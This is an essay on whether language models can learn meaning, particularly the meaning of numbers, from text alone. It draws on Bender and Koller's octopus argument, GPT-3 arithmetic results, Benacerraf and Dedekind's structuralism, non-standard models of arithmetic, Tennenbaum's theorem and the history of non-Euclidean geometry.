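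O handles small talk well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has never encountered a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in response to similar messages. A may well accept this, but she is supplying the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A. She has only a few sticks and begs for advice, but O can't give her any useful help.

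Searle assumed that a system could perform perfectly and argued that it still would not understand. Bender and Koller go further, claiming that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Unlike Searle's conclusion, this claim could in principle be contradicted by evidence.

"Climbing towards NLU" cites research on children to support its claim that meaning cannot be learned from form alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learn names for things when they and an adult attend to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what any learner must do, because children see far less text than a language model and have different abilities.

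Julian Michael raises a more general doubt in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He notes that if meaning were unlearnable because it is absent from the data, the same would be true of every hidden cause, yet statistical methods often recover hidden causes. A hidden Markov model, for instance, describes a system that passes through unseen states and emits a visible signal in each. From the signals alone, one can sometimes work out how many states there are and how they follow one another, leaving only the task of matching the inferred states to the real ones.

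### Java programs and worked sums

Bender and Koller's second example uses Java code to avoid the vagueness of ordinary language. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. In the example, a language model trains on all the correct Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run. They argue that it should fail when asked for a program's output, because the code does not include information on how to execute it. In a companion example, a model trains on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions, then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

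Other researchers pointed out to them that code on GitHub contains unit tests, short passages in which a programmer writes down what a program should return. A test might be

`assertEquals(add(3, 5), 8)`

which reports an error unless `add` returns 8 when given 3 and 5. Bender and Koller accept that one could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such pairs. They call this "partial grounding", and add that the developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests.

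Michael doubts that last condition. Once the text has reached `assertEquals(add(3, 5),` the next token is the value of `add(3, 5)`, so predicting it well amounts to working out what the program does. The learner therefore doesn't need to be told that tests are special. But Michael adds that programmers choose which cases to test, and if their choices are biased, a learner may be unable to separate their habits from the behaviour of the language.

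The sentence "3 + 5 = 8" looks much like a unit test. It gives a question and its answer, and ordinary text contains many such sentences. If the meaning of "+" is a function from pairs of numbers to numbers, as the meaning of a Java program is a function from inputs to outputs, then each worked sum gives one case of that function. The "8" in the sum is only a numeral, but so is the `8` in the unit test, which Bender and Koller accepted as partial grounding. They could fairly object that sums in text are less reliable, since a computer has run the test but nothing checks a sum in a novel. *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for example, has made "two plus two equals five" a familiar sentence. But most printed sums are correct, because somebody worked them out.

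By their own standard for Java, text partly grounds the operations of arithmetic. A learner can find out from worked sums what "+" does to numerals, but it does not follow that it can find out how the numeral "8" relates to eight coconuts. Someone who thinks that "8" means a quantity will regard that relation as the part that matters.

### The arithmetic prediction

Bender and Koller also tested arithmetic on a real model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In an appendix, they report giving it the words "Three plus five equals" and letting it continue five times. Four continuations began with "seven", "six", "ten" and "five", and the other gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

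If GPT-2 had continued with "eight" one time in five, there would still have been about a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that none of the five samples did so. If it had continued that way half the time, the chance would have been only 3%. The test therefore shows that GPT-2 was unreliable, but not that it had learned nothing about the sum.

Michael has a different complaint. He calls the test "out-of-task" because GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, and web pages include fiction in which characters get sums wrong. In one of the five samples, the wrong answer opens a scene between the Disney characters Elsa and Olaf. That is not an absurd way to continue a web page. To find out whether a model can add, one has to make clear that it should answer correctly.

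GPT-3 soon provided a better test. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020, some weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, against 774 million for the version of GPT-2 in the appendix, and was trained only on next-token prediction. Brown and colleagues asked it questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?". It got about 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt, and all of them right with worked examples. On three-digit additions, the examples raised its score from about 34% to 80%. Such a large gain from showing the model what was wanted supports Michael's complaint. Even with examples, though, it got only about 26% of four-digit additions and about 9% of five-digit additions right.

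"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports that a search of the training text found fewer than 1% of the paper's three-digit addition problems, so GPT-3 had probably not seen most of the answers in that form. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3 and that it got the arithmetic right.

### What the failed prediction refutes

These results refute the claim that no pure language model could complete a simple sum, since GPT-3 did so and was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. GPT-3's poor scores on longer numbers don't change this, because the claim was about three plus five.

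The claim that symbols alone do not supply meaning never depended on arithmetic scores, so good scores do not refute it. Frege's imagined student derives theorem 71, and Searle's man writes 八 correctly every time, without either knowing what the symbols mean. Bender and Koller wrote that if programs trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. They can make the same argument about addition.

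If, as that response holds, adding correctly doesn't require knowing what numbers are, then GPT-2's failure to add was not evidence that it didn't know what they are. The appendix can support the argument only if GPT-3's success at addition counts at least a little against it.

As Michael points out, the claim that a form-only system would fail some sufficiently sensitive test is also very hard to refute, since no list of passed tests rules out a harder one. He recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about what pronouns refer to that was meant to require common sense. When someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed, she answered that it would then not be the test they had thought it was. She was largely right, because researchers later found patterns in the questions that made them easier than intended.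 But someone who gives that answer every time a system passes a test is no longer letting evidence count against their view. Michael suggests looking at how a system produces its answers, and especially at whether it can handle cases unlike those it has seen.

Michael also asks how much meaning a learner could pick up before any contact with the world. Suppose the octopus has learned from the cable where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and vivid to washed-out, without knowing what any of these words stand for. It swims to the surface, and A shows it examples of each extreme. It can now pick out lavender without having been shown anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

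The lesson on land could be even shorter for number words. O may already know from the cable that "two" follows "one", that "eight" follows "seven", and that three plus five is eight. A puts down a coconut and says "one", then puts another beside it and says "two". If O grasps that each word in the list goes with one more coconut, it can work out by itself how many coconuts "eight" refers to. It will have learned nearly everything else it knows about eight from the cable.

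## The structural view: to know the relations is to know the numbers

Critics say that the octopus could learn from the cable how eight relates to other numbers and still not know what eight is. Structuralists reply that a number has no nature beyond its relations to other numbers, so there is nothing further to know. Their claim is about the numbers themselves, so it goes beyond Hilbert's claim that axioms can fix what the word "point" means.

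### Ernie and Johnny

The best-known argument for this view is by Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*. He imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn to count. A set is a collection, and its members may themselves be sets, so one can build endlessly many sets from the empty set ∅, which has no members. Once the boys know their sets, their parents only have to tell them which ones other people call numbers. The two families choose differently:

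| Number | Ernie's set | Johnny's set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |
| the number after *n* | *n* itself together with all the members of *n* | *n* as the only member |

Ernie's definition is John von Neumann's and Johnny's is Ernst Zermelo's, which is the reverse of what their names suggest.

Both boys can prove the ordinary laws of arithmetic. They agree that 7 + 5 = 12, that 17 is prime, and that a basket holds twelve apples if one can pair the apples with the numbers from 1 to 12. But they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Ernie's 17 contains every smaller number, including 3, while Johnny's 17 has a single member, 16. When they ask ordinary people, who have used numbers all their lives, the people don't understand the question.

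Each boy's definition does everything one could reasonably ask of an account of number. If 3 were a particular set, at most one of the definitions could be right, and there would have to be some reason to prefer it. But they differ only in ways that have nothing to do with how anyone uses number words. Benacerraf thinks it absurd that one could be correct though nobody could give a reason for saying so, and he concludes that numbers are not sets. He then extends the argument to every other kind of object, because any endless series with a suitable order would serve as well as the boys' sets. Objects, he writes, "do not do the job of numbers singly"; on his view, to be 3 is just to come after 2 and before 4 in such a series.

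Some philosophers deny that the two definitions are equally good. Avron and Grabmayr (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, argue that mathematical practice favours von Neumann's sets over Zermelo's. Steinhart, in *Why Numbers are Sets*, concludes that the natural numbers are von Neumann's sets, partly because each number is then the set of all smaller ones, counting from zero. These are good reasons for a mathematician to choose one definition, but they are weak evidence about what 3 was before anyone had thought of sets. Benacerraf had already accepted that a theory may identify 3 with a set, and objected only to claiming to have discovered which set it is. He also pointed out that Gaisi Takeuti had reduced a standard set theory to a theory of ordinal numbers, so one might equally say that sets are really numbers.

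One can deny that numbers are von Neumann's or Zermelo's sets without accepting structuralism. Gómez-Torrente (2015) argues that numbers are neither these sets nor positions in a structure.

### Counting and number words

Benacerraf thought there was more to number than order, and he distinguished two kinds of counting. Intransitive counting is reciting the numbers without counting anything, as a surgical patient does aloud while the ether takes effect. Transitive counting is counting things, such as marbles, by pairing them with the numbers from 1 upwards. Transitive counting requires a series to count with, but someone can learn to recite the series without learning to count things, like the toddler with her crackers.

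The American philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that an account of number need not mention counting things, because anyone who can pair things off can count with any endless series. Benacerraf disagreed and treated counting as part of what number is. A learner that has mastered the series from text would therefore need nothing more to understand number on Quine's view, but on Benacerraf's it must also be able to use the series to count things, which could be the words in a sentence.

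Benacerraf also required that people be able to work out the order of the series. His counterexample divides the positive whole numbers into two groups, those that encode a valid formula of logic and those that don't, and then takes a number from each group in turn. No program can write out the resulting endless series in order, because it would have to decide which formulas are valid, and no program can do that for all of them. He regards such a series as useless for counting, because nobody could recite it or use it to find out which of two collections is larger.

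At the end of the paper, Benacerraf suggests doing without numbers altogether and keeping only number words. People count by pairing things with words, so the sequence of words works like a ruler, and nobody asks what a ruler's marks refer to. "Two", "zwei", "2" and binary "10" are interchangeable because each marks the same place in its own sequence. If this is right, a language model trains on the same sequence that arithmetic requires. Benacerraf calls his suggestion a modified formalism. Unlike the version Frege attacked, it gives number words a use outside the game of manipulating symbols, which helps explain why people chose these axioms over others.

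### Dedekind's number series

The structural idea is much older than Benacerraf's paper. In 1888 the German mathematician Richard Dedekind published a short book asking what numbers are and what they are for. He described a system with a first element, 1, and an operation that leads from each element to the next. In modern terms, he set four conditions:

1. Every element has a next element, which also belongs to the system.
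2. The system contains only what one can reach from 1 by repeatedly going to the next element.
3. 1 does not come next after any element.
4. Different elements have different next elements.

The hours on a clock face fail the third condition, because 1 comes after 12. The ordinary numbers together with a separate endless chain of elements fail the second.

Dedekind proved that any two systems that meet the conditions have the same structure. He paired the first element of one with the first element of the other, then the next with the next, and so on. The second condition ensures that this pairing reaches every element of both systems, and the third and fourth ensure that no element gets two partners. Logicians call axioms categorical if all their interpretations match in this way.

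For example, the even numbers 2, 4, 6, … meet the conditions if "next" means adding two. The third element is 6 and the fifth is 10. Dedekind defined addition and multiplication using only "next", so in this system the third element times the fifth is the fifteenth. This makes 6 × 10 equal 30, and someone outside the system would protest that it is 60. Someone who had grown up with the system would get every sum right, because "6" has the same role in it that "3" has in ordinary arithmetic.

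Dedekind then said that we "create" the natural numbers from any one of these systems by disregarding everything about its elements except their order. This step has puzzled readers ever since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dedekind's Contributions to the Foundations of Mathematics* discusses the worry that it would make numbers into private mental items. On another reading, the step is purely logical, and a statement is true of the numbers if it holds in every system that meets the conditions. Dedekind also explained counting, using the numbers from 1 to *n* as a tally, but he added this afterwards, whereas Frege had built counting into his definition of number.

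If Dedekind created new objects, they have only relational properties. Benacerraf denies that such objects exist. The difference hardly matters for a learner, because on either view someone who knows the relations isn't missing any fact about what 3 is.

### Conceptual roles in language models

Structuralism is a view about numbers, and it doesn't explain how a learner's word "three" comes to mean anything. Conceptual-role theories offer an explanation, which is that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend such a theory against the octopus argument, which they say assumes that reference determines meaning. Borchmann's *Language Models Model Language* (2025) draws on their paper and gives the example of "perpetual motion machine", a phrase people understand although no such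 machine exists.

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers cannot tell from a language model's architecture, training data or training objective whether it has meanings, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. This directly answers Bender and Koller, who argued from the training data. A learner that receives only expressions may still build states that stand in the right relations, and experiments have to determine whether a given network has done so. If its state for "eight" has no systematic connection with its states for "seven" and "nine", the theory gives no reason to credit it with the concept.

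Mathematical words are the strongest examples for this theory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives "prime number", "justice" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people don't get directly from perception. A person who knows that 7 is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it knows a relation that text can state in full. "Coconut" is a harder case because coconuts have a taste and a weight that no text contains, whereas 7 has no comparable properties if Benacerraf is right.

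The survey also reports that about half of the language-processing researchers polled in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Reference at second hand

Another reply accepts that reference is required but denies that each speaker needs their own contact with the thing referred to. People refer to Giuseppe Peano without having met him. Many would identify him only as the person who discovered the axioms for arithmetic, which Dedekind had found first, but they still refer to Peano because they picked up the name from others who used it for him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. People have already used the strings in the training text to refer to things, so a model that continues the practice might inherit their reference.

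The idea that speakers inherit a word's reference from earlier speakers works better for "Peano" than for "8". A chain of speakers leads back to people who met Peano, but no chain leads back to an encounter with the number 8. A platonist would have to explain how the first users of "8" connected the word to an abstract object before anyone could inherit that connection. If Benacerraf is right that number words have no single referents, speakers can inherit only the way people use them.

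### The case for an outside anchor

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors that language models compute with, which are lists of numbers, could be about anything outside the model. They argue that relations between words or internal states are not enough. As Rhee recounts, they separate several things that people call grounding. Relational grounding is the way words depend on one another for their meaning, and sensorimotor grounding is the connection with perception and movement. Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it represents, and they hold that relations between words cannot supply it.

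They don't think a model needs a camera or a body, however. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. The information must come through some causal route, which may pass through other people's writing. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age without having that function, whereas a fuel gauge has it because an engineer chose the gauge to show the fuel level. In a network, training would have to give a state this function by keeping it because it tracks something in the world.

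Inferentialists hold that a sentence gets its meaning from what follows from it and what it follows from, but even they may accept that meaning needs some connection to something outside inference. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that the inferentialist account also requires some interaction with the world, as when someone points and says "this is a cat".

Numbers fit the causal condition badly, because the number 8 causes nothing. But collections of eight things have effects, and a writer who sees eight ships may write "eight ships". A state that helped a network predict such reports could carry information about the size of collections. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account therefore allows that a text-trained model could refer to collections of eight things, even if not to the abstract number 8.

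Numbers also need less of an anchor than most things, because the relations in the ordinary number series are enough to distinguish each number from the others. If we start from zero, 0 is the only number that does not come after another, 1 is the only one that comes next after 0, and so on, so 3 can't be confused with 4. Relabelling the numbers would make some of these statements false. In some other structures, such as the multiplication table in modular arithmetic, one can relabel the elements and keep every statement of their relations correct, so the relations don't show which element is which.

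They still leave open how the number series applies to collections. A learner who said the next number word only at every second coconut would call sixteen coconuts "eight", even if its arithmetic were faultless. The octopus's short lesson on land would correct this mistake, so critics are right that something is missing, but in the case of numbers it is small.

### Constructing a non-standard interpretation

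The structuralist assumes that a learner can get the right relations from text. Logic gives a reason to doubt this, because the sentences of ordinary formal arithmetic are also true of a series with extra numbers besides the natural numbers.

Dedekind's second condition excludes extra elements, and to state it precisely he had to speak of collections of elements. In Peano arithmetic as logicians usually write it, "for every *x*" covers only numbers. Such a system is called first-order. It replaces Dedekind's condition with induction, applied to one formula at a time. One can then construct a non-standard interpretation, that is, one whose structure differs from that of the ordinary numbers:

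1. Take the list *T* of all first-order sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers and use only `0`, `S`, `+`, `×` and `<`. It includes the Peano axioms and every correct sum, so it is far more than any real text contains.
2. Add a new name, *c*, and the endless list of axioms *c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2, and so on.
3. Choose any finite part of the enlarged list. It contains only finitely many of the new axioms. If the one with the largest numeral is *c* > 1000, let *c* stand for 1001. The ordinary numbers then make every sentence in this part true.
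4. Apply the compactness theorem, which states that a list of first-order sentences has an interpretation if every finite part of it has one. The reason is that proofs are finite. If the whole list led to a contradiction, the proof would use only finitely many of its sentences, but step 3 shows that any finite part is true of something. And in first-order logic, every list that does not lead to a contradiction has an interpretation.
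5. In an interpretation of the whole list, *c* stands for something greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. All the sentences in *T* are still true.

The new series begins with the ordinary numbers, but it doesn't end there:

$$0,1,2,3,\dots\qquad \dots,c-1,\,c,\,c+1,\dots\qquad \dots,2c-1,\,2c,\,2c+1,\dots$$

*T* includes the sentence that every number except 0 has a number just before it, so *c* − 1 must exist. It is not an ordinary number either, because if it were 1,000, *c* would be 1,001. The same reasoning applies to every extra number, so there is no smallest one. The numbers reached by counting up or down from *c* form a chain. Doubling *c* gives a number in another chain beyond that one, and there are more chains between the two.

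The construction is consistent with induction, because induction applies only to properties that a formula in the language can express. If some formula picked out exactly the ordinary numbers, induction would prove that every number is ordinary, since zero is ordinary and so is the number after any ordinary number. The construction shows that there is no such formula.

Knowing every sentence in *T* would therefore not enable a learner to rule out *c*. Real texts also contain phrases such as "and so on" and "only finitely many", which do seem to rule it out. A sceptic will answer that the learner has to interpret these phrases too.

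An arithmetic test would never reveal this uncertainty. Every sentence in *T* is true in both interpretations, so a learner with the non-standard series in mind would give the same answers as everyone else. A learner with only the Peano axioms would be slightly worse off, because Gödel's theorem implies that some sentences are true in some interpretations of the axioms and false in others.

### Plus and quus

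Saul Kripke raised a related problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, using only finite data. He defined an operation called "quus":

$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic objects that they should have answered 5, because by "plus" they have always meant quus, an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum they had done before fits both operations.

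The comparison of ordinary and clock addition raised the question of which rule a learner will pick up from examples. Kripke asks what makes it true that someone has one rule and not another. Having always been disposed to answer "125" to 68 + 57 doesn't seem to be enough, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a complete list of the answers they would give doesn't show which are mistakes.

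The same doubt arises about a network. GPT-3 gets four in five three-digit additions right. That score fits a network that adds but sometimes makes mistakes, and it also fits one that flawlessly computes a strange operation whose results match addition in those cases. Finding that the network carries digits by the same procedure across problems, with one unreliable step, would favour the first description. But calling the step unreliable assumes that the network was supposed to add.

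Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, point out how this differs from the problem about *c*. Someone who follows quus will eventually get a particular sum wrong, which a large enough test could expose, but no test of arithmetic could expose *c*, because someone with a non-standard interpretation never gets a sum wrong.

### Reply from second-order logic

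One way to exclude *c* is to return to something like Dedekind's original condition. In second-order logic, one can speak of every collection of numbers and state induction in a single axiom:

$$\forall X\,\big[\,0\in X\ \wedge\ \forall n\,(n\in X\rightarrow S(n)\in X)\ \rightarrow\ \forall n\,(n\in X)\,\big]$$

Under the second-order induction axiom, any collection that contains 0, and contains the next number whenever it contains a number, must contain all the numbers. The non-standard series violates this axiom because its collection of ordinary numbers contains 0 and the number after each of its members, but not *c*. Dedekind's proof then shows that all interpretations that satisfy the axioms have the same structure. The compactness theorem does not hold for second-order logic read this way, so it cannot be used to construct a non-standard series again.

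The reply works only if "every collection" really covers every collection. If a learner's idea of a collection leaves out the collection of ordinary numbers, the axiom is also true of the non-standard series. The sceptic can therefore ask how the learner came to understand "every collection", and answering with more axioms would raise the same question about them.

Tim Button and Sean Walsh have proposed proving the uniqueness of the number structure inside second-order logic, without first describing that logic's interpretations from outside. Picollo and Waxman, in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, accept that this arguably explains how people pick out a unique structure, but argue that it doesn't fully explain how mathematical language gets determinate content.

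### Reply from Tennenbaum's theorem

A different reply appeals to calculation. Some non-standard interpretations are countable, so each of their elements, including *c*, can be labelled with its own ordinary whole number. Stanley Tennenbaum proved that, for a non-standard interpretation of Peano arithmetic, no program can take the labels of any two elements and return the label of their sum, however the labels are assigned. The same is true of multiplication. Kaye summarizes the result in *Tennenbaum's Theorem for Models of Arithmetic* by saying that Peano arithmetic has no computable non-standard interpretations.

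The proof for addition uses two lists of whole numbers, *A* and *B*, with no number in common. A program can print each list, but no program can sort all the whole numbers into two groups with *A* in one and *B* in the other. Logicians know that such pairs exist. Any non-standard interpretation has an element *d* such that the *n*th prime, $p_n$, divides *d* for every ordinary *n* in *A* and for no *n* in *B*. If a program could add in this interpretation, it could find out whether 5 divides *d* by trying each element *q* until $q+q+q+q+q$, plus a remainder from 0 to 4, equals *d*. The search must succeed, because division with remainder always works in Peano arithmetic. By doing the same for every prime, the program could sort the whole numbers into two groups with *A* in one and *B* in the other, which is impossible. So no program can add in the interpretation.

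The philosophical argument is that when people learn arithmetic, they learn how to compute sums, so the addition they have in mind must be computable. Tennenbaum's theorem then implies that the numbers they have in mind are the ordinary ones. Halbach and Horsten discuss this proposal in *Computational Structuralism* (2005), and Button and Smith count them among its supporters. It would also support the view that language models can learn what numbers are from text, since text is full of instructions for addition.

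Button and Smith accept the theorem but deny that it answers the sceptic. An operation is computable if some program always delivers the result after a finite number of steps. To understand that definition, one must already know which numbers are finite, and the sceptic doubts that we know this. Button and Smith compare the appeal to the theorem with a much simpler argument. Each ordinary number has only finitely many numbers below it, and any interpretation with this property is standard. Nobody would expect this argument to persuade the sceptic, because it relies on the notion of finiteness, as does the definition of "computable".

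Halbach and Horsten tried to avoid the circle by treating computability as a practical matter of what people can do with signs. Button and Smith reply that people can in practice add only fairly small numbers. An account that covers all the other numbers has to describe what people could do in principle, given any finite amount of time, and so it relies on the disputed notion again. In a 2002 talk, Walter Dean appealed instead to the limits on what people can compute in a reasonable time. He took this to mean at most $cn^k$ steps for an input of size *n*, where *c* and *k* are fixed numbers. But *c*, *k* and *n* must themselves be ordinary numbers. According to Button and Smith, Dean later had reservations about his argument.

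Button and Smith suspect that the sceptic's problem is confused, at least in its simplest form, and they don't conclude that nobody knows what the numbers are. The sceptic asks us to treat all of mathematics as an uninterpreted language, but then relies on mathematics we already understand to prove that non-standard interpretations exist. A more careful sceptic could avoid this by arguing only that people who believe in these structures cannot explain how they refer to one of them. This raises the general question of how people can refer to abstract objects at all, which Button and Smith don't think proving more theorems will answer.

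### People are in the same position

All of this applies to human learners too. Benacerraf remarked that people learn the first few numbers with small collections and then learn how to generate "the rest", which "always remains a relatively vague matter". Most learn only that the numbers never run out. Counting real coconuts does not help, because nobody has counted far enough to tell the ordinary series from one that also contains *c*.

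Some philosophers hold that people still have a definite idea of the number series that goes beyond anything they can write down. Wright (1994), discussing the philosopher Michael Dummett, explains that if every attempt to set this idea out leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, then what people mean by "number" goes beyond how they use the word. Wright adds that this is a difficulty only for those who assume that every such statement is true or false whether or not anyone can prove it.

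If critics claim that people have this extra idea and language models don't, they have to explain how people acquired it, given that people's lessons were as finite as a model's training text.

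## What non-Euclidean geometry shows, and where the formalist argument stops

People who believe their idea of number goes beyond anything they can write down are trusting a kind of intuition that once misled mathematicians in geometry. For about two thousand years, mathematicians regarded Euclid's geometry as the only possible geometry and the true description of space. One of its axioms, the parallel postulate, seemed less obvious than the rest. In a later, equivalent form, it states that through any point not on a given line, there is exactly one line in the same plane that never meets the given line. Many people tried to derive the postulate from the other axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* (2013) quotes the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1796 that every attempt had failed but that nobody could doubt the postulate.

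### Saccheri's theorems and his verdict

In 1733 the Italian Jesuit Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove the parallel postulate by assuming it false and looking for a contradiction. He drew a base, raised two equal perpendiculars at its ends and joined their tops. The two angles at the top are equal, but without the postulate they might be right, obtuse or acute. Saccheri showed that obtuse angles would make straight lines finite, whereas Euclid allowed a line to be extended as far as one likes.

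Saccheri derived strange theorems from the acute-angle hypothesis, but no contradiction. Under it, no triangle can exceed a certain area, and some lines approach each other forever without meeting. Two triangles with the same angles always have the same size, so nobody can draw a scale copy of a figure. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, Saccheri concluded that the hypothesis was "absolutely false" because it was "repugnant to the nature of straight lines".

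His theorems were correct and now belong to hyperbolic geometry, which Bolyai and Lobachevsky later developed. He rejected them because they did not fit his idea of a straight line, although no axiom he was using ruled them out. Some historians suspect that he didn't believe his own verdict and gave it only to avoid criticism.

### A second geometry

János Bolyai in Hungary and Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia independently published the new geometry around 1830. In place of the parallel postulate, they assumed that many lines through the point miss the given line. Both found formulas for triangles that closely resemble those for triangles on a sphere. One result, in modern notation, is that a triangle with angles α, β and γ, measured in radians, has

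$$\text{area}=k^2(\pi-\alpha-\beta-\gamma)$$

where *k* is a fixed length. The angles therefore always add up to less than two right angles, and since they cannot be negative, no triangle has an area greater than $\pi k^2$. This is the limit that Saccheri had found. The axioms do not determine *k*. If it is very large, triangles of ordinary size are so nearly Euclidean that no instrument could detect the difference.

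Very few people accepted the new geometry at first. Its consistency was in doubt, because deriving many theorems without a contradiction doesn't rule out finding one later.

### Lines inside a circle

In 1868 the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami gave an interpretation of the new geometry using figures that Euclid would have recognised. The interpretation gives each geometrical term a new meaning:

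| Term | What it stands for in the disc |
|---|---|
| point | a point inside a fixed circle, not on its edge |
| line | a chord of the circle, without its end points |
| distance from *A* to *B* | $\tfrac12\ln\dfrac{UB\cdot AV}{UA\cdot BV}$, where the chord through *A* and *B* ends at *U* and *V*, in the order *U*, *A*, *B*, *V* |
| congruent figures | figures that one can carry onto each other by a transformation that takes the disc to itself and chords to chords |

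Suppose the circle has radius 1 and its centre is at (0, 0). Take the horizontal chord through the centre as the first line, and the point *P* = (0, ½) above it. A chord through *P* with slope *m* has the equation

$$y=\tfrac12+mx$$

If *m* is not zero, the extension of the second chord crosses the height of the first, *y* = 0, at $x=-1/(2m)$. With slope 1, the crossing is at *x* = −½, inside the circle, so the two chords meet. With slope ¼, it is at *x* = −2, outside the circle, where there are no "points", so the chords never meet. Each of the infinitely many slopes from −½ to ½ gives a chord that misses the first one. The chords at the two extremes are the lines that Saccheri found repugnant, which get ever closer to the first chord as they run towards a shared end on the edge, but never meet it.

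The other axioms still hold. For example, any two points inside the circle lie on exactly one chord. A chord can be extended indefinitely because the edge is infinitely far away under the new distance. Successive steps of length 1 from the centre lead to points 0.762, 0.964, 0.995 and then 0.9993 of the way to the edge, but never reach it. The transformations in the table preserve this distance and can carry any point to any other, so figures can move without changing size. Angles also need a new measure, which agrees with an ordinary protractor only at the centre.

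This proves that the parallel postulate does not follow from the other axioms, if Euclidean geometry is consistent:

1. Suppose someone had derived the parallel postulate from the other axioms.
2. Read every line of the derivation with the meanings in the table. Each axiom becomes a theorem of Euclidean geometry about chords, and the rules of inference lead from theorems to theorems.
3. The last line would then be a Euclidean theorem that exactly one chord through *P* misses the first chord.
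4. Euclidean geometry also proves that infinitely many do, so it would contradict itself.

The same reasoning shows that the new geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, since any contradiction in it would become a contradiction about chords.

### What the history shows about referents

Formalists can fairly cite this history as evidence. In his work on the cubic, Bombelli calculated correctly with a sign that had no agreed referent. Saccheri's case is stronger evidence because he had a referent in mind and wrongly rejected his own theorems because of it. Someone who knew only the axioms and rules would have had no reason to reject them.

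Frege himself gave an argument on the same side. In projective geometry, which deals with points, lines and planes but not with distances, swapping the words "point" and "plane" throughout any theorem about space gives another theorem. Frege imagined two rational beings, one of whom perceives as a point what the other perceives as a plane. They would agree about every theorem, and he concluded that they could still communicate. Shipley (2015) explains in *Frege on the Foundation of Geometry in Intuition* that the philosopher Michael Dummett took this to mean that people could understand geometrical statements without sharing our intuitions, much as a blind person can use the word "red" correctly. Shipley objects that this reading leaves it unclear what it is to understand "point", and brings Frege close to Hilbert, whom Frege opposed. Frege continued to hold that the axioms of geometry are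 truths about space and rest on intuition.

But Bolyai and Lobachevsky, who developed the new geometry, thought it might be true of physical space, so they were not just manipulating signs. In some of his work, Lobachevsky built geometry from contact between solid bodies. He defined distance using a third body that touches two separate ones, and a plane as all the points equally far from two given points. The history is therefore better evidence that derivations can be trusted when their terms have no referents than that people can find new mathematics without thinking about referents.

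The independence proof itself relied on an interpretation, because nobody can show that the parallel postulate doesn't follow from the other axioms just by producing more derivations. Decades of derivation from the new axioms had convinced few people, but Beltrami's disc and a similar one by the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann soon persuaded most mathematicians.

### Interpretation as translation

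A formalist can reply that the disc only provides a way to translate one formal system into another. Any derivation in the new geometry is a list of strings. A program can replace "point" with "pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) with $x^2+y^2<1$", "line" with an expression for a chord, and the other terms in the same way. It can then insert a proof of each translated axiom and output a derivation in a formal system for Euclidean geometry with coordinates. None of this requires the program to understand what a point is. The result is about the two formal systems, and says that a contradiction in the one for the new geometry would yield a contradiction in the Euclidean one.

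This reply is correct, and it shows that someone can check the proof without believing in geometrical objects. It doesn't explain how anyone would find the dictionary. There are endless ways to replace one set of words with another, and nearly all of them turn axioms into false statements. Mathematicians were guided by what they already knew about curved surfaces and how to map them onto flat ones.

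The translation also only moves the question of consistency from one system to another. Hilbert translated geometry, including Euclid's, into statements about numbers by giving each point coordinates. Geometry is therefore consistent if the theory of those numbers is, but the translation gives no reason to think that theory is consistent. Knowing that the program works for every derivation, however long, also requires reasoning about all finite strings, which is the kind of reasoning Frege said formalists could not do without.

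### Choosing a geometry for physical space

Once there were two consistent geometries, people could ask which one describes physical space. Bolyai and Lobachevsky expected the answer to come from measurement. Lobachevsky tried astronomical observations, but his results were inconclusive.

*Geometry and Experience* (Einstein, 1921) gives the best-known account of how the two questions differ. In "purely axiomatic geometry", the axioms implicitly define words such as "point" and "straight line", and the theorems do not describe real objects. Einstein wrote of mathematical propositions that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". "Practical geometry" adds a claim about the world, for example that solid bodies fit together as Euclid's theorems describe, and that claim can be false.

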